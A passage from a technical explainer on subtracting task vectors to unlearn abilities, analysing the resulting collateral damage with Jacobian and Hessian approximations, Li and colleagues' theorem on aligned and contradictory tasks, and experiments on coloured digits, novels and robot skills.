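where J(x) is now the gradient at θ, the weights that receive the edit. It has one entry per weight, the rate at which the output rises as that weight rises. (A network with several outputs has one such gradient for each.) Suppose that τ changes two weights by +0.03 and −0.01, and that the gradient for some input is 2 for the first weight and 5 for the second. Then τ · J(x) is 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.01, and with λ = 0.5 the output falls by only 0.005. The input depends on both weights, but the two effects nearly cancel.

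In the linear approximation, the edit leaves the model's outputs on benign inputs unchanged if and only if τ · J(x) = 0 for all of those inputs. Liu, Yin and colleagues prove that this Jacobian criterion is equivalent to weight disentanglement. They expand the output for an input twice, first with both task vectors applied and then with only the vector for that input's task. Weight disentanglement requires the two outputs to be equal, and they differ only by the other vector's product with J(x), so that product must be zero.

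Their analysis also shows how shared features lead to damage. The product τ · J(x) is a sum over the columns of each weight matrix, with one column per feature. A column contributes only if training on the target changed it *and* the output on the benign input is sensitive to it. Either the change or the sensitivity is close to zero in every column when the target and the benign input share no features, but both are usually nonzero in a shared feature's column, so damage is likely unless the contributions cancel. Comparing two task vectors can miss this problem because it can occur even if training on the control did not change that column.

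There is another way to write the same product that connects it to the training data. If an engineer fine-tunes a linearised model by gradient descent, every step adds some multiple of the gradients at the training inputs. For a single output, the task vector is therefore a weighted sum, τ = Σ β_i J(x_i), over the target's training examples. The change in output on a benign input x becomes

−λ Σ β_i J(x_i) · J(x)

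The product J(x_i) · J(x) is the *neural tangent kernel*, a measure of how similarly the network's output on two inputs responds to changes in the weights. Benign inputs are at risk when their gradients resemble those of the target's training examples. If the final layer outputs a weighted sum of activations, the gradient for its weights is the list of activations, so inputs with overlapping representations interfere with each other unless the terms cancel. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for tasks with little overlap in CLIP and found that the kernel components the model used for the satellite task were much stronger on satellite photographs than on pictures of cars.

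To summarise the effect on a whole control, one can average the squared change in output over its inputs. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging*, write this average, for a vector with coefficient 1, as

E[(τ · J(x))²] = τᵀAτ, with A = E[J(x)J(x)ᵀ]

Merging experiments suggest this quantity matters in real networks. The team fine-tuned CLIP with a penalty on the average squared change, measured on stand-in images instead of the other tasks' data. The merged models were more accurate when the stand-in images better covered the other tasks' gradients. Across eight collections of images, the correlation between accuracy and the team's measure of poor coverage was −0.98, or −0.76 without the two most extreme collections. A metric called τJp uses the same product to predict interference, and some training methods penalise it.

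### How much performance the control loses

A change in output isn't yet a loss of performance. Let L_B be the loss on a control B. Expanding it around the weights θ gives

L_B(θ − λτ) ≈ L_B(θ) − λ τ · ∇L_B(θ) + ½λ² τᵀH_Bτ

∇L_B is the gradient of B's loss, and H_B is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves in each direction. If the model already does B about as well as nearby weights would allow, the gradient is close to zero and the middle term drops out. The damage is then approximately

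½λ² τᵀH_Bτ

Doubling λ quadruples it. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) uses the same kind of quadratic expression to describe what a model forgets during ordinary fine-tuning.

The direction of the task vector matters as much as its length, since two vectors of equal length can do very different damage. Song and Zheng describe the loss around a trained model as a basin whose width depends on the Hessian. The weights can move far in a flat direction with little effect, but even a small move in a steep direction can raise the loss a lot. Subtracting the task vector for ability A harms ability B when training on A has moved the weights in a direction where B's loss is steep.

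If the loss is half the mean squared error and B's errors are close to zero, the curvature H_B is the matrix A above, calculated on B's inputs, so the damage is half the average squared change in B's outputs. For a classifier, the curvature also depends on how confident the model is. With two possible labels, the loss on an example has curvature p(1 − p) with respect to the model's output score, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the same small shift in the score does about 25 times less second-order damage to the confident answer.

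Removal of the target, A, doesn't always grow with λ² as the damage to B does. If fine-tuning can still improve A a good deal, A's loss gradient is not close to zero, and at first A's loss rises in proportion to λ. Halving λ then halves the removal but cuts the damage to B to a quarter, so a smaller λ removes more of A relative to the damage it does to B. If the model already does A about as well as it can, both losses grow with λ², and reducing λ doesn't improve the ratio of removal to damage. This may partly explain why Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a skill most effectively when fine-tuning had improved it most.

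The assumption of a zero gradient is questionable because pretraining minimises the average loss over a mixture of texts, so even at a perfect minimum only the gradient of that average is zero. If toxic text makes up a share p of the mixture, then p∇L_toxic + (1 − p)∇L_rest = 0, so the two gradients point in opposite directions. Fine-tuning on toxic text begins by moving the weights against ∇L_toxic, which raises the loss on the other texts. Subtracting that step lowers their loss, so a very small negation could slightly improve performance on the other texts on average before the quadratic term outweighs the gain. An adjacent ability could still get worse from the start if the change in weights that improves performance on toxic text also improves that ability.

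Subtracting several task vectors adds a further complication. For two vectors with the same coefficient, the damage is

½λ² (τ₁ᵀH_Bτ₁ + τ₂ᵀH_Bτ₂ + 2τ₁ᵀH_Bτ₂)

The last term can be positive or negative, so two edits together can do more or less damage than the sum of their separate effects. If the two vectors are identical, the combined damage is four times that of one edit.

### Two perpendicular tasks that still interfere

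A model with two weights shows why subtracting one task vector can damage another task even when the cosine between the two vectors is zero. Let the model's output be f(x) = w · x, with both weights starting at zero. Task A has one input, (1, 0), with target output +1. Gradient descent on the squared error gives w = (1, 0), so τ_A = (1, 0). Task B has two inputs, (1, 1) with target +1 and (1, −1) with target −1. The only solution is w = (0, 1), so τ_B = (0, 1). The cosine between τ_A and τ_B is zero.

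Subtracting τ_A with λ = 1 from the model that has learned B, with w = (0, 1), changes the weights to (−1, 1). The output for (1, 1) falls from 1 to 0, and the output for (1, −1) falls from −1 to −2, so B's summed squared error rises from 0 to 2. Subtracting τ_B does not damage A, because it changes only the second weight, and the second component of A's input is zero.

The formulas give the same result. In this model J(x) is simply x, and τ_A · x equals 1 for both of B's inputs. The Hessian of B's summed squared error is

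H_B = 2[(1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ + (1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ] = 4I

where I is the identity matrix, so the predicted damage is ½ × λ² × 4 = 2λ², or 2 when λ = 1. With λ = 0.5 the error is only 0.5, a quarter as much.

The cosine doesn't reflect the damage because B's two examples change the first weight in opposite directions. Training on (1, 1) alone would give the task vector (½, ½), whose cosine with τ_A is 0.71. Training on (1, −1) alone would give (−½, ½), whose cosine with τ_A is −0.71. When the model trains on both, the changes to the first weight cancel, so τ_B's first entry is zero. But the outputs for both inputs still depend on that weight and are correct only if it stays at zero.

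Liu, Yin and colleagues use the angle between task vectors in place of the angle between τ and J(x), but only under conditions that this example violates. They assume that a task's gradients are similar from one input to the next, with a variance much smaller than the squared length of their average. Here the gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their average is (1, 0), and the variance and the squared length are both 1. Their argument also works only if the loss pushes the outputs on all of a task's examples in roughly the same direction, while B requires one output to rise and the other to fall. As a result, B's average gradient points along τ_A instead of τ_B. Any task that requires a model to distinguish two similar kinds of input could have this structure, so the example is less contrived than its small size suggests.

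It also shows how accuracy can hide early damage. Suppose B only requires the output to have the right sign. After the edit, the outputs are 1 − λ and −1 − λ. Both signs stay correct until λ reaches 1, even though the squared error grows as λ increases. A control measured only by accuracy may look unharmed over a range of coefficients and then fail suddenly.

### From adding to subtracting

Reversing the sign of a task vector reverses the linear term in the loss but not the quadratic one. If the model is already at its best on B, the linear term is zero, so adding and subtracting τ_A do the same damage to second order. In the example, adding τ_A to the model that has learned B gives w = (1, 1), and B's outputs become 2 and 0. The summed squared error is again 2. Evidence from merging about which directions sharply increase the loss on a control therefore also applies to negation.

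When two tasks agree on a weight, adding one task's vector can help the other task, but subtracting it can harm that task. For example, a task C might consist only of B's first example, in which the input (1, 1) needs the output +1. At the starting weights (0, 0), the output is 0. Because A and C agree on the first weight, adding τ_A moves the output to 1, which solves C, while subtracting τ_A moves it to −1.

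The asymmetry can persist after the model has learned C. With w = (½, ½), adding τ_A raises C's output from 1 to 2, and subtracting it lowers the output to 0. The squared error is 1 in both cases, but if C only requires a clearly positive output, as many classification tasks do, the addition is harmless and the subtraction destroys the ability. To first order, subtracting CLIP's vector for handwritten digits should reduce the model's accuracy on house numbers, because adding the vector raised it. Li, Zhang and colleagues have proved more exact results on aligned and contradictory tasks for a simplified transformer.

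The two causes of interference that Yadav and colleagues identified, sign conflicts and redundant changes, work differently under negation. Where A and B have a sign conflict, subtracting A's change moves the weight in the same direction as B's training did. This can help, or it can overshoot if B's weight is already where it should be. Redundant changes can't dilute anything, because a single vector involves no averaging, but they still move weights that a control may depend on and contribute little to removing the target. Since keeping the largest 20% of a task vector preserved performance on its own task, much of the remaining 80% could in principle cause damage without helping to remove the target. Whether it does depends on the control's gradients, which trimming by size ignores.

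### Where the approximation fails

These formulas describe small changes to the starting weights, and subtracting a whole task vector may not be a small change. In CLIP, fine-tuning alone moves the weights beyond the range where a linear approximation is accurate. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that applying an ordinary task vector to the linearised model gave much lower accuracy on the vector's own task than applying it to the real network. If the approximation is poor for the task that produced the vector, there is little reason to trust its exact numbers for a control task.

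The first correction comes from the curvature of the network's output. Including it, the squared change in output after negation is

λ²(τ · J(x))² − λ³(τ · J(x))(τᵀK(x)τ) + terms in λ⁴

where K(x) is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Liu, Qian and colleagues derive the corresponding expression for adding a vector, where the λ³ term has a plus sign. Adding and subtracting the same vector can therefore do different amounts of damage once λ is large enough for this term to matter. The curvature also weakens the Jacobian criterion. Even if τ · J(x) is exactly zero, the output still changes by about ½λ² τᵀK(x)τ.

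The loss function can make the quadratic formula fail even when the network is perfectly linear. Suppose a two-label classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, and an edit with λ = 0.2 lowers its output score by 1. With the small linear term included, the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.015, close to the true 0.017. At λ = 1 the score falls by 5, and the same calculation predicts a rise of 0.17, but the true rise is 0.91 and the classifier chooses the wrong label. Small edits do little damage to an ability the model performs with high confidence, so their effect is a poor basis for predicting the effect of a large edit.

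A guarantee for larger edits needs a bound on the curvature along the whole path. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) gives such a guarantee for cases where the linear term vanishes. In the notation used here, if the curvature never exceeds M in size between the original and the edited weights, the control's loss changes by at most (M/2)λ²‖τ‖². *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) reports that the Hessian's eigenvalues, which measure curvature, typically stay below 200 for networks trained on standard image datasets. With M = 200, an edit of length 0.01 can raise the loss by at most 0.01. For an edit of length 1, the bound is 100, which is too loose to be useful.

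Unlearning methods that take many small steps have an advantage over plain negation because they can change direction as the gradients change, although damage can still accumulate. *How Hard Can It Be?* recalculates its approximation at every step. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) projects an update so that selected losses do not change to first order, and the remaining change grows only with the square of the step size. Plain negation fixes its direction before the edit begins, so the engineer can only choose the coefficient, which sets how far to go. The engineer then has to test the controls at that coefficient, because their behaviour near zero may not predict their behaviour there.

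## How the relation between two tasks changes the outcome

Subtracting a task vector tends to hurt a control task that agrees with the target and can help one that opposes it. In *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, which introduced the output correlation α̂, Li and colleagues formalize this observation as a theorem. They work out which coefficients remove one task while keeping another, and find that these depend mainly on how the two tasks are related.

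### Tasks defined by a single pattern

The proof concerns a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a single layer. Its input is a list of P tokens, each a vector x, and its output is one number:

f(X; θ) = (1/P) Σ_l a_lᵀ ReLU( Σ_s V x_s softmax_l(x_sᵀ W x_l) )

The matrix W determines how strongly token l attends to token s, and the softmax turns these strengths into shares that add up to 1. The matrix V transforms the tokens, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the fixed vectors a_l combine the results. Fine-tuning changes only W and V. The correct label y is +1 or −1, and the sign of f is the model's answer. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f), which is zero once f has the right sign and a size of at least 1.

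The task's labels depend on a pattern μ. Every token is +μ, its opposite −μ, or one of M filler patterns that don't affect the label. The label is +1 if +μ occurs more often than −μ. For example, an input of ten tokens with four copies of +μ, one of −μ and five fillers has the label +1.

Li and colleagues classify the relation between the target task A and the control task B by α, the cosine between their patterns. The tasks are *irrelevant* if α is 0, *aligned* if it is positive and *contradictory* if it is negative. For example, they are aligned if red suggests an odd number in both tasks, and contradictory if red suggests an odd number in one and an even number in the other.

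### What the theorem states

The edited model in the theorem is

θ_edited = θ_pre + τ_B − λτ_A

(In the paper, the coefficient has the opposite sign, so negative values mean subtraction.) The theorem assumes that fine-tuning used large enough batches and enough steps to bring each copy's expected loss on its own task down to the order of a small number ε. Then, for suitable values of λ,

loss on B ≤ Θ(ε) + |λ|β and loss on A ≥ Θ(1)

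Θ(ε) means a fixed multiple of ε, and Θ(1) means a fixed positive number that doesn't shrink as training gets better. So the control stays nearly intact and the target fails. The quantity β is small, on the order of 1/d for tokens with d dimensions according to Li and colleagues' slides. Theorem 2 allows these coefficients:

| Relation | α | Coefficient λ |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 or more |
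| Contradictory | Below 0 | From just above 0 to the order of 1/α² |
| Aligned | Between 0 and 1 − c | From −c/2 to 0 |

For irrelevant tasks, the only damage comes from the term λβ, so the coefficient can be fairly large before performance on the control task drops. For contradictory tasks, the coefficient also has an upper limit, which is higher when the correlation is weaker.

For aligned tasks, the theorem oddly permits *adding* a little of the target's vector but not subtracting any, because c is a fixed positive number and the allowed values of λ are zero or negative. If α is 0.5, for example, c must be below 0.5, and one may add up to about a quarter of the vector. In Remark 2, Li and colleagues say that a suitable coefficient exists only when α is small, and that unlearning therefore gets harder as tasks become more aligned. This understates the problem, since the allowed range contains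 no unlearning. In their slides, they state the theorem only for α ≤ 0, which omits the aligned case.

### Why the sign of the correlation matters

In this model, fine-tuning on a task changes W so that tokens carrying the task's pattern attend to one another, and makes a sizeable share of the rows of V grow along +μ or −μ. Whenever the patterns of tasks A and B overlap, subtracting A's vector partly undoes both effects for B.

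The attention part depends on α², because the pattern appears on both sides of W:

μ_Bᵀ(W_B − λW_A)μ_B ≈ (1 − λα²) μ_BᵀW_Bμ_B

Subtraction therefore weakens the control's attention whether the tasks are aligned or contradictory. At λ = 1/α², the factor reaches zero and the model can no longer pick out the tokens that matter for B. This sets the upper limit on λ for contradictory tasks, which is around 4, up to a constant, when α = −0.5.

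The part that depends on V is proportional to α itself, so here the sign counts. Keeping only the leading terms, and counting an output as positive when the answer is right, the edited model gives roughly

output on B ≈ 1 − λα

output on A ≈ α − λ

With λ = 1 and α = −0.5, the control's output rises to 1.5 and the target's falls to −1.5. With α = 0, they are 1 and −1. With α = 0.5, they are 0.5 and −0.5, so the control has lost half its output. (The figures for the target are cruder, because its tokens also lose attention, which can bring its output closer to zero.)

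The hinge loss on an aligned control is then about λα, so it starts to grow as soon as λ is above zero. The proof includes a matching lower bound for aligned tasks, where the control's loss is at least on the order of λα until it reaches a constant. The theorem alone doesn't establish that this damage must occur, because it only lists coefficients that are sufficient for success.

The pattern reverses for merging, where the second vector is added instead of subtracted. A companion theorem shows that a single coefficient can then work for both tasks if they are irrelevant to each other or aligned, but not if they are contradictory. A pair of tasks that merges well is therefore a poor candidate for removing one and keeping the other.

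The theorems still hold when each part of the task vector is replaced with a rank-one approximation, so the results apply to LoRA as well. They also hold when the many small rows of V's update are deleted. In this model, trimming small changes would not prevent damage to an aligned control, because the damage comes from the large rows, which point along μ_A and therefore partly along μ_B.

### Sorting digits by colour

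In the first experiment, Li and colleagues tested a small image classifier, ViT-Small/16, on the coloured digits described earlier. The control was the task in which 95% of digits follow the rule that odd is red and even is green. Each of the other three tasks served in turn as the target, and the team applied the target's vector with a range of coefficients.

| Relation | Odd digits that are red in the target task | Output correlation | Result at the best coefficient for unlearning |
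|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 50% | 0.164 | Target 50.34%, control 95.02% |
| Aligned | 90% | 0.891 | λ = 0, so nothing removed |
| Contradictory | 5% | −0.849 | Target 4.97% |

All three results agree with the theorem. For irrelevant tasks, accuracy on the target task fell to chance while accuracy on the control task stayed high. For aligned tasks, the two accuracies rose and fell together, and no coefficient removed the target task while preserving the control.

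The edited models seem to have sorted digits by colour and ignored their shape. Calling every red digit odd and every green digit even would score 95% on the control, 50% on the irrelevant target and 5% on the contradictory one, which almost exactly matches the measured scores. If the test sets differ only in their colours, the two scores in the irrelevant case imply that the edited model was right on nearly every digit whose colour followed the control's rule and on fewer than 1% of the others. The edit counts as a success by the experiment's measure, even though the ability that survived is a shortcut.

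The 4.97% accuracy in the contradictory case is far below the 50% that guessing between two answers would give, so the model still has the information, and anyone who noticed could reverse its answers. For a harmful skill, a score near chance would be better evidence of removal.

The failure in the aligned case is what the theorem predicts, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the two tasks are nearly the same. Let p be a classifier's accuracy on digits whose colour follows the rule, and q its accuracy on the rest. The classifier scores 0.95p + 0.05q on the control and 0.90p + 0.10q on the target, so the two scores can never differ by more than 5 percentage points. No edit could make a model fail at one task and succeed at the other, so the test cannot show whether the failure comes from a weakness of task-vector negation or from the similarity of the tasks.

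### Subtracting a book

The second experiment is closer to a realistic removal. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*. They then fine-tuned the original Phi-1.5 on only the first Harry Potter book to get a task vector for that book, and subtracted the vector from the model trained on all three. They scored the model's text for each book with Rouge-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the text and the original share in the same order.

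The output correlation with the first Harry Potter book is 0.498 for the second book and 0.239 for *Pride and Prejudice*. Li and colleagues repeated the test with LoRA at rank 32, which trains 0.35% as many weights, and again with LoRA on Phi-3-small, which has 7 billion weights. The table gives the fall in Rouge-L at λ = 1, the largest coefficient they tried.

| Book | Phi-1.5, full fine-tuning | Phi-1.5, LoRA | Phi-3-small, LoRA |
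|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter 1 (target) | 37.23% | 35.53% | 55.61% |
| Harry Potter 2 | 34.71% | 24.11% | 52.29% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 15.13% | 13.83% | 20.65% |

With full fine-tuning, the second Harry Potter book lost almost as much as the first, although the subtraction was meant to leave it intact. *Pride and Prejudice* lost less than half as much. The order is the same in all three runs, which supports the claim that damage increases with alignment.

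One figure in the last column is doubtful. The paper reports that the second book's score on Phi-3-small fell by 52.29%, but a drop from 0.2688 to 0.1563, the scores it lists, is a fall of 41.9%. The order of the books is the same with either percentage.

LoRA may have done somewhat better than full fine-tuning on Phi-1.5. It removed nearly as much of the target but took 24% from the second book, compared with 35% for full fine-tuning. Li and colleagues treat the two runs as equivalent, and one comparison on one set of books is too little evidence to conclude that low-rank vectors are more selective.

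A 15% loss on *Pride and Prejudice* is considerable for a novel by another author from another century. Some of it may come from general damage to the model's English rather than from what the books share. The experiment can't separate the two because it has no control outside the three books. The Rouge-L scores are also low throughout. The target's fell from about 0.22 to 0.14, but even unrelated English passages score well above zero because they share some words in the same order. Without a score for the original Phi-1.5, before any training on these books, it is hard to tell how much of the target was left.

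### How far the result reaches

The theorem covers one layer, two labels and one pattern per task. A harmful behaviour in a large language model probably depends on many patterns, some shared with a given control and some not, and a single α can't describe that. The proof also starts from random weights close to zero, so its "pre-trained" model has no earlier abilities to lose, and the result doesn't apply to broad controls such as fluency. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that task arithmetic in CLIP failed almost completely without pre-training. It may therefore work in the theorem because the patterns are assumed to be perpendicular, and in large networks for a different reason.

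A more basic problem is that the theorem does not quite describe removal. Its starting model (λ = 0) is θ_pre + τ_B, which was trained on the control and never had the target's vector added. If the two tasks are irrelevant to each other, this model fails at the target before any subtraction, and that failure meets the theorem's criterion for successful unlearning. This also explains how the aligned case can allow a small addition, since a model that never fully learned the target can have a little of the target's vector added and still do badly at it.

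The damage from removing a task depends on the model's starting point. In the simplified picture above, subtracting λτ_A lowers the output on the target task A by λ and the output on the control task B by λα. If a model has learned both tasks and outputs 1 on each, bringing the target to zero takes λ = 1 and leaves the control at 1 − α. In the theorem's setting, the target's output starts at only α, so λ = α brings it to zero and leaves the control at 1 − α². For α = 0.5, the control ends at 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. The theorem's setting is easier, so real removals should do more damage.

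The book experiment does start from a model that has learned the target. In the simplified picture, a control should lose α times as much as the target, so the second Harry Potter book should have lost about half as much as the first, and *Pride and Prejudice* about a quarter as much. With full fine-tuning on Phi-1.5, they lost 93% and 41% as much. Exact agreement is not expected, because Rouge-L is not proportional to the model's output. The output correlation ranked the two controls correctly but predicted the size of their losses poorly. Even the ranking rests on little evidence, since the experiment covered only three books and two models from the same family.

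Better evidence that the relation between abilities matters comes from other methods. Wybitul and colleagues kept the data fixed and varied how much a model's representations of biology overlapped with those of other subjects. They tested three unlearning methods, none of which was task-vector negation, and found that these generally did less damage when the overlap was smaller.

This matters for safety work because a single scalar coefficient, λ, cannot separate strongly aligned tasks. In the simplified picture, changing λ does not alter the ratio between what the target loses and what the control loses. If writing insults and recognising them had a correlation of 0.9, reducing the first to zero would leave the second with a tenth of its output. The model might still label the clearest insults correctly, because its output would have the right sign, but small disturbances could reverse its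 answers. A smaller λ would preserve more of the model's ability to recognise insults, but also more of its ability to write them.

This limits λ but leaves open whether an edit in a different direction could do better. *How Hard Can It Be?* proves that, for small steps, even the best direction does more collateral damage as the gradients of the two tasks align. Still, Cai and colleagues' experiment with invented authors, which did remove something the model had learned, suggests there is room for improvement. Among the 30 weights that subtraction raised most, most of the changes were in the direction that increases the loss on the authors to be kept. The relation varied across other weights, so a coefficient low enough to protect one weight could be needlessly low for another.

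## How to measure the damage

Li and colleagues' experiment with books lacked a control for general damage to the model's English. Even with such a control, whether an edit passes can depend on the test chosen. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) subtracted eight task vectors, one at a time, from each of four CLIP-type image models. With λ = 1, average accuracy on the target fell by 30.1 points. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 71.5% to about 70%, well above the floor Ilharco and colleagues used, which was 95% of the original accuracy. But accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures, fell from 77.0% to 63.5%, a retention of 83%, which is well below that floor.

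The choice of control can also change which method looks better. In the same experiment, an alternative that edits only the last layer lost 2.7 points on CIFAR-100, while negation lost 13.4. On ImageNet, the alternative lost 4.2 points and did worse than negation.

### Which controls to test

Broad controls, such as ImageNet, show whether the model still works at all. Subtraction should do the most harm on adjacent controls, because they share structure with the target. It also helps to test an unrelated control with as little in common with the target as possible, such as long division for a model that has had insults subtracted. A loss there suggests general damage.

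*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) orders its control questions by their distance from the target, to catch damage that broad controls miss. The researchers took 584 topics from a set of exam questions about biological weapons, searched Wikipedia for up to a thousand related articles per topic, and had a language model write multiple-choice questions about each article, about 353,000 in all. They then tested eight unlearning methods, none of them negation, on an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Accuracy fell most on topics near the target and, for nearly all the methods, recovered as topics got further from it. Earlier tests of the same methods on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, had found only minimal losses. Two of the methods lowered accuracy steeply at every distance, the pattern expected from general damage.

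An average over a large control set hides damage to concepts close to the removed one. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, made a classifier of handwritten digits forget the digit 9. Its accuracy fell more on the digits whose internal representations were closer to those of 9. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found the same pattern in a language model's answers. A tester who samples controls at random will mostly pick ones far from the removed concept, and will underestimate the harm to the few that are close.

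### How to score what survives

Plain retention, s_after / s_before, understates the damage on multiple-choice tests, where guessing alone earns a score c. Subtracting c from both scores, to get (s_after − c) / (s_before − c), helps account for guessing. With four options, a fall from 75% to 50% is 67% retention by the plain formula but 50% by the adjusted one, because the model has lost half of its advantage over guessing.

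A paper that reports mean retention should always report retention on the worst control too. If a model keeps its full score on nine controls and drops to zero on the tenth, mean retention is 90%, even though a user who needs the tenth ability has lost it entirely.

Perplexity needs a different formula because it rises as a model gets worse. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, divide the damage to a control by the removal achieved on the target:

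ρ = log(PPL_B after / PPL_B before) / log(PPL_A after / PPL_A before)

ρ is 0 when the control is undamaged and 1 when it is damaged as much as the target. Su and colleagues made language models forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages, then tested them on those passages, on others about the same subject and on passages about other subjects. In one test using gradient ascent on a Llama model, perplexity rose on average to 4.97 times its original value on the target, 3.49 times on the same subject and 2.31 times on other subjects. These averages give a ρ of about 0.78 for the same subject and 0.52 for the others.

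Collateral damage looks smaller when measured by accuracy than by perplexity. On multiple-choice questions about the same passages, the edited model lost 9.3 percentage points on the target, 3.6 on controls from the same subject and 2.9 on controls from other subjects. The controls' losses were therefore only 39% and 31% of the target's, though both measures rank the three groups in the same order. Perplexity is calculated over every word of a passage, so it may reflect harm to the model's prose that doesn't stop it from picking the right answer.

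Some researchers compare the edited model with one retrained from scratch without the target's data, instead of with the original. Dolgova and Stich argue for this because leaving out the data may itself lower performance on a control, and the edit does not cause that part of the loss. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison on adjacent controls by subtracting the edited model's accuracy from the retrained model's on the examples most similar to the target. Retraining a large language model is rarely affordable, so the original is the practical reference.

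### How to compare two edits

A weak edit does little damage because it removes little, so two methods should be compared at the same level of removal. The fairest comparison uses each method's *trade-off frontier*, the best retention it can reach at each level of removal. Wybitul and colleagues compared their models at the point where the loss on biology texts had risen by 0.4 from each model's own loss before the edit. They also stopped each run soon after the loss on biology passed that of a model trained without biology articles. They argue that beyond that level, a higher loss reflects damage to the model rather than removal of knowledge.

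It is also possible to fix the retention and compare the removal. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, mix the edited weights with the original ones until a set share of the control score returns. For negation, a mixture with a share *a* of the edited weights is

(1 − a)θ + a(θ − λτ) = θ − aλτ

which is the same as using a smaller λ. Gradient ascent needs this correction badly. Before mixing, it had wiped out both the targets and the controls on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. After mixing, in the test that removed 10% of the authors from a Llama model, it scored 0.49 on the target (from 0.83) and 0.70 on the controls. A gentler method, negative preference optimization, scored 0.37 and 0.78, so it removed more and kept more. The score is 1 minus the share of an answer that the model must see before it can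 complete the rest word for word.

The data for choosing λ should be separate from the data for the final test. Suppose a tester runs 20 trials at each λ and picks the smallest λ at which the model never succeeds on the target. A model that still succeeds 10% of the time has a 12% chance of failing all 20 trials (0.9²⁰), so the tester will sometimes pick a λ that is too small. Choosing the λ with the best control score has a similar bias, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually a little too high.

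A random edit of the same size is a useful baseline, but the tester has to state whether size is measured in the weights or in the outputs. Park and Cho's random baseline for adding tasks cut CIFAR-100 accuracy from 75.8% to 33.0%, whereas the random vectors of Ilharco and colleagues lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by only a few points. But Park and Cho matched the size of the intended change in outputs, and the weight change needed to produce it could have been much larger.

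### An audit of ten robot skills

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) took most of these precautions in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, where they edited vision-language-action policies. These networks take in camera images and a written instruction and output a robot arm's movements. The main policy, MergeVLA, has about 1.4 billion weights and had learned ten tasks in the LIBERO simulator. For each task, the team fine-tuned a separate copy of a shared starting model with LoRA, computed the task vector and subtracted it from the ten-task policy. The edited policy then attempted all ten tasks, 20 times each. Full attempts matter because a slightly wrong movement changes what the camera sees next, and small errors can build up until the task fails.

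The team counted a target as suppressed if its success rate was 20% or less. An edit separated the target from the controls if the controls also averaged at least 40%, which is a lenient standard. With λ = 1, the ten edits had three kinds of outcome:

| Outcome | Subtracted skills | Target success | Mean control retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target separated from controls | Open the middle drawer; put the wine bottle on the cabinet; open the top drawer and put the bowl inside; push the plate; put the cream cheese in the bowl | 0–15% | 44–65% |
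| Target not suppressed | Put the bowl on the stove; put the bowl on the cabinet; turn on the stove | 30–100% | 10–44% |
| Everything lost | Put the bowl on the plate; put the wine bottle on the rack | 0% | 0% |

The three edits that failed to suppress their target still caused damage. Subtracting "turn on the stove" left that skill at 100% but cut performance on the other nine by almost two-thirds.

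For the five skills that separated, the team then chose a λ for each and tested it from 20 new starting positions:

| Subtracted skill | λ | Target successes | Mean control retention | Success on the worst control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.75 | 0 of 20 | 78% | 35% |
| Wine bottle on the cabinet | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% |
| Bowl in the top drawer | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 48% | 0% |
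| Push the plate | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% |
| Cream cheese in the bowl | 1.25 | 0 of 20 | 4% | 0% |

All five targets stayed at zero, so a test of the targets alone would have given a perfect result. But mean retention was only 52%, and four of the five edits reduced at least one control to zero.

The cream cheese result shows how a bad rule for choosing λ can increase the damage. In the first round, λ = 1 reduced the target's success rate to 15%, with 64% retention. The rule required a success rate of 0%, which took λ = 1.25, and at that setting the model retained almost nothing else. The team chose this coefficient from the target's success rate alone, since it had measured controls during selection for only three of the five skills. By contrast, lowering λ for the drawer skill from 1 to 0.75 still gave 0% on the target, and retention was 78% on the new positions, compared with 44% in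 the first round.

An earlier test on four of the skills included a random edit with the same length as a task vector. The random edit lowered the success rate for putting the bowl in the top drawer from 95% to 40%. Subtracting the middle-drawer vector lowered it to 0%, so more than half of that loss could have come from the size of the change alone. The wine bottle skill fell to 15% after the subtraction but only to 85% after the random edit, so most of its loss depended on the direction of the change. These shares are rough because the test used one random edit and 20 attempts per skill.

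### Negation against the alternatives

Wang and colleagues compared negation with other methods on the drawer skill, using the same nine controls and starting positions. Every method reduced the drawer skill to 0 successes in 20 attempts.

| Method | Mean control success | Worst control |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 93.3% | 85% |
| Negation | 73.9% | 35% |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0% |
| NegGrad+ | 66.1% | 0% |
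| Gradient-Difference | 88.3% | 35% |
| Retraining without the skill | 95.6% | 85% |

NegGrad+ and Gradient-Difference combine gradient ascent on the target with ordinary training on the controls. Negation beat one and lost to the other, although it used no data at the time of the edit. It did need the fine-tuned copy. The retrained policy succeeded in 172 of 180 trials and the unedited one in 168, a difference well within chance.

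The control task with the worst result under both negation and Gradient-Difference was putting the bowl in the top drawer, which also starts with opening a drawer. The policy succeeded in 7 of 20 trials under each of these edits, compared with 17 with no edit and 18 after retraining. A policy can therefore open the top drawer reliably without being able to open the middle one, so removing the middle-drawer skill did not require damaging this adjacent one.

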